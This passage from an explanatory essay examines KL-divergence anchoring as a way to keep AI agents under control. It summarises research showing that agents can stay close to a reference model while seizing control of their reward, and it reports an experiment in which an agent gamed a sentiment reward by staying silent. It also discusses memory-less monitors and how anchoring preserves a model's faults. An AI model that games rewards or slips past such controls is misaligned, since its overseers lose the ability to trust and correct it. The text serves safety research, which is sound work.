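If the reference has the same weights as the agent and reads the same note, it also refuses with probability 0.5, so the KL divergence is zero even though the agent's behaviour has changed greatly. If the agent's weights have also changed, the divergence measures only the difference caused by the weights.

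If the reference is not given the note, it still refuses with probability 0.9, and KL(new‖reference) is 0.51. This comparison detects the change, but the divergence also includes the effects of everything useful in the memory. Suppose the memory records which of eight commands a company uses to publish its software. Without the memory, the reference gives each command a probability of one-eighth, while the agent always picks the right one. The divergence is then ln 8, or 2.08, about four times as large as for the lost refusals.

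Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, worked out what this kind of comparison penalizes. To help agents learn faster, they trained them with a KL penalty toward a second policy that could not see part of the situation. For a simulated walker, the hidden part might be its destination, so the second policy learned a general way of walking. They showed that the average penalty is at least as large as the mutual information between the hidden part and the agent's actions, which measures how much the actions depend on the hidden part. The same applies to memory, so a penalty toward a reference that cannot read the notes discourages the agent from using them, whether they are harmful or helpful.

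A developer could run both comparisons to see whether a change came from the weights or the notes. If the agent's weights are frozen, the developer can use the divergence only as a warning, because a penalty corrects a model only through training. Redwood Research suggests a related check, in which a copy of the model without the long-term memory monitors the agent's actions. It notes that the copy may lack the context needed to recognize a bad action.

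### When the reference only predicts trusted behaviour

A reference model may be a poor substitute for the behaviour that developers trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an agent given a KL penalty for departing from a model that predicts what trusted people would do. They argue that the agent can stay close to this model and still do things those people never would.

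The basic problem is that an agent can stay close to a model that predicts trusted people well and still be far from those people in KL divergence. Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and the predictive model gives it a probability of 0.001. KL(trusted‖model) can then be about 0.001, which makes the model an excellent predictor. An agent that matches the model exactly also takes the action with probability 0.001, so KL(agent‖model) is zero but KL(agent‖trusted) is infinite.

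Their main theorem covers situations unlike any the model has seen. The model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to explanations that a shorter computer program can express. For any event that has never happened before, the theorem says that some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward after it while satisfying roughly

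KL(new‖model) ≤ K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, here the reward function, a test for whether the event has happened, and a number that depends on the targeted reward and the history so far. The constant d is small, and all quantities are in bits.

The proof pairs each explanation of human behaviour with a copy that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts reward-maximizing actions. If the copy's program is 20 bits longer, it starts with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. Both fit all past data equally well, so no amount of that data can lower the ratio. After the event, the predictor must give the reward-maximizing policy at least that fraction of its probability, so the agent can switch to this policy with a divergence of about 20 bits.

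The bound covers the agent's whole remaining life. If the programs total 100 bits, the divergence is at most about 69 nats (the natural-logarithm units used for KL elsewhere). Over a million tokens, that is about 0.00007 nats per token, which would look negligible on a training chart. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token. More data on human behaviour hardly helps, because simple events without precedent keep occurring. They note that developers of self-driving cars still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

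Several assumptions stand behind the alarming conclusion:

- The reward is imperfect, and a near-maximal reward requires behaviour that people would reject, such as taking control of the reward itself.
- The agent is capable enough to find that behaviour.
- The reference resembles the ideal predictor, which no real computer can run.
- The three programs are short. The one for the target is the hardest to judge, and the bound permits much less if it is long.

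Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The design of the agent's network capped its total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

When allowed to diverge from the reference model by 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Much of the divergence came at the start, as the agent moved the conversation into this pattern, and staying silent after that added little. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated ordinary Mixtral's transcripts better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons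 and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

A policy can stay within 10 nats of KL divergence from the reference model while always doing something the reference does once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. The agent had exploited a simple pattern to which Mixtral, the reference model, assigned too high a probability. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behaviour while staying close to the reference, but it does not show that the most rewarding policies are generally simple, and the behaviour it produced was rude rather than dangerous.

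Switching to another measure of distance would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy. With KL, an action at least stays impossible if the reference gives it zero probability.

### Asking for help, and some replies

Cohen and colleagues instead propose a more cautious reference, building on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The reference gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour. If an action has probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under three explanations, the reference gives it 0. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for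 help.

With high probability, the true explanation is among the plausible ones. When it is, the reference never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so KL(new‖reference) is at least as large as KL(new‖trusted), and limiting the first also limits the second. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute such a reference efficiently for a language model. The method would also hold an agent back from better actions that look unlike anything people do.

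In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader questioned whether imitation is the weak point, since an agent that can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards extend further, because a person might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took steps that person would never have thought of. This reply defends letting agents depart from familiar behaviour, so it is an argument against tight anchoring in general. A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether outputs look normal in summary as well as token by token.

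The argument applies less directly to a deployed agent whose reference is an approved model. If the developer trusts that model's own behaviour, the reference is itself the trusted policy. But testing can justify that trust only in situations similar to those tested. In new situations the approved model is also extrapolating, and an agent under strong pressure to earn reward can amplify behaviour that the approved model would rarely show.

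### The cost of preserving mistakes

Anchoring preserves the reference model's mistakes as well as its good behaviour. The optimal policy that Korbak and colleagues describe keeps any behaviour that the reward does not affect, including faults, which can then remain indefinitely. Faults that the reward discourages may also survive if the anchoring penalty is strong.

Suppose an approved model answers a certain kind of dangerous request 90% of the time, and its developer rewards refusing with 1 and answering with 0. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, the optimal policy refuses more than 99.9% of the time. With β at 0.5, it refuses only 45% of the time. The stronger penalty kept cheating rare in the earlier example of a coding agent, but here it hinders the correction of an existing fault, because a single penalty strength restrains both harmful and helpful changes.

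Subramani and colleagues think that refining an agent's values will often be both desirable and necessary. Philosophical progress can unite value systems that seemed incompatible, and an agent may have to change its view of what the world contains to understand it more accurately. They also see a possible benefit in continual learning, since a developer who notices bad behaviour could quickly train the agent out of it. A strong penalty for departing from the original model would slow that correction and could even hide the need for it. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks to hear about disagreements Claude reaches after genuine reflection, but a penalty computed on questions about values would discourage a model from giving any answer that its earlier version would not have given.

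Developers can correct the reference model before anchoring later versions to it, but they can fix only the faults that someone has noticed, and they must decide which changes count as improvements. Chan leaves open how flexible a model's values should be and calls the question partly ethical and social.
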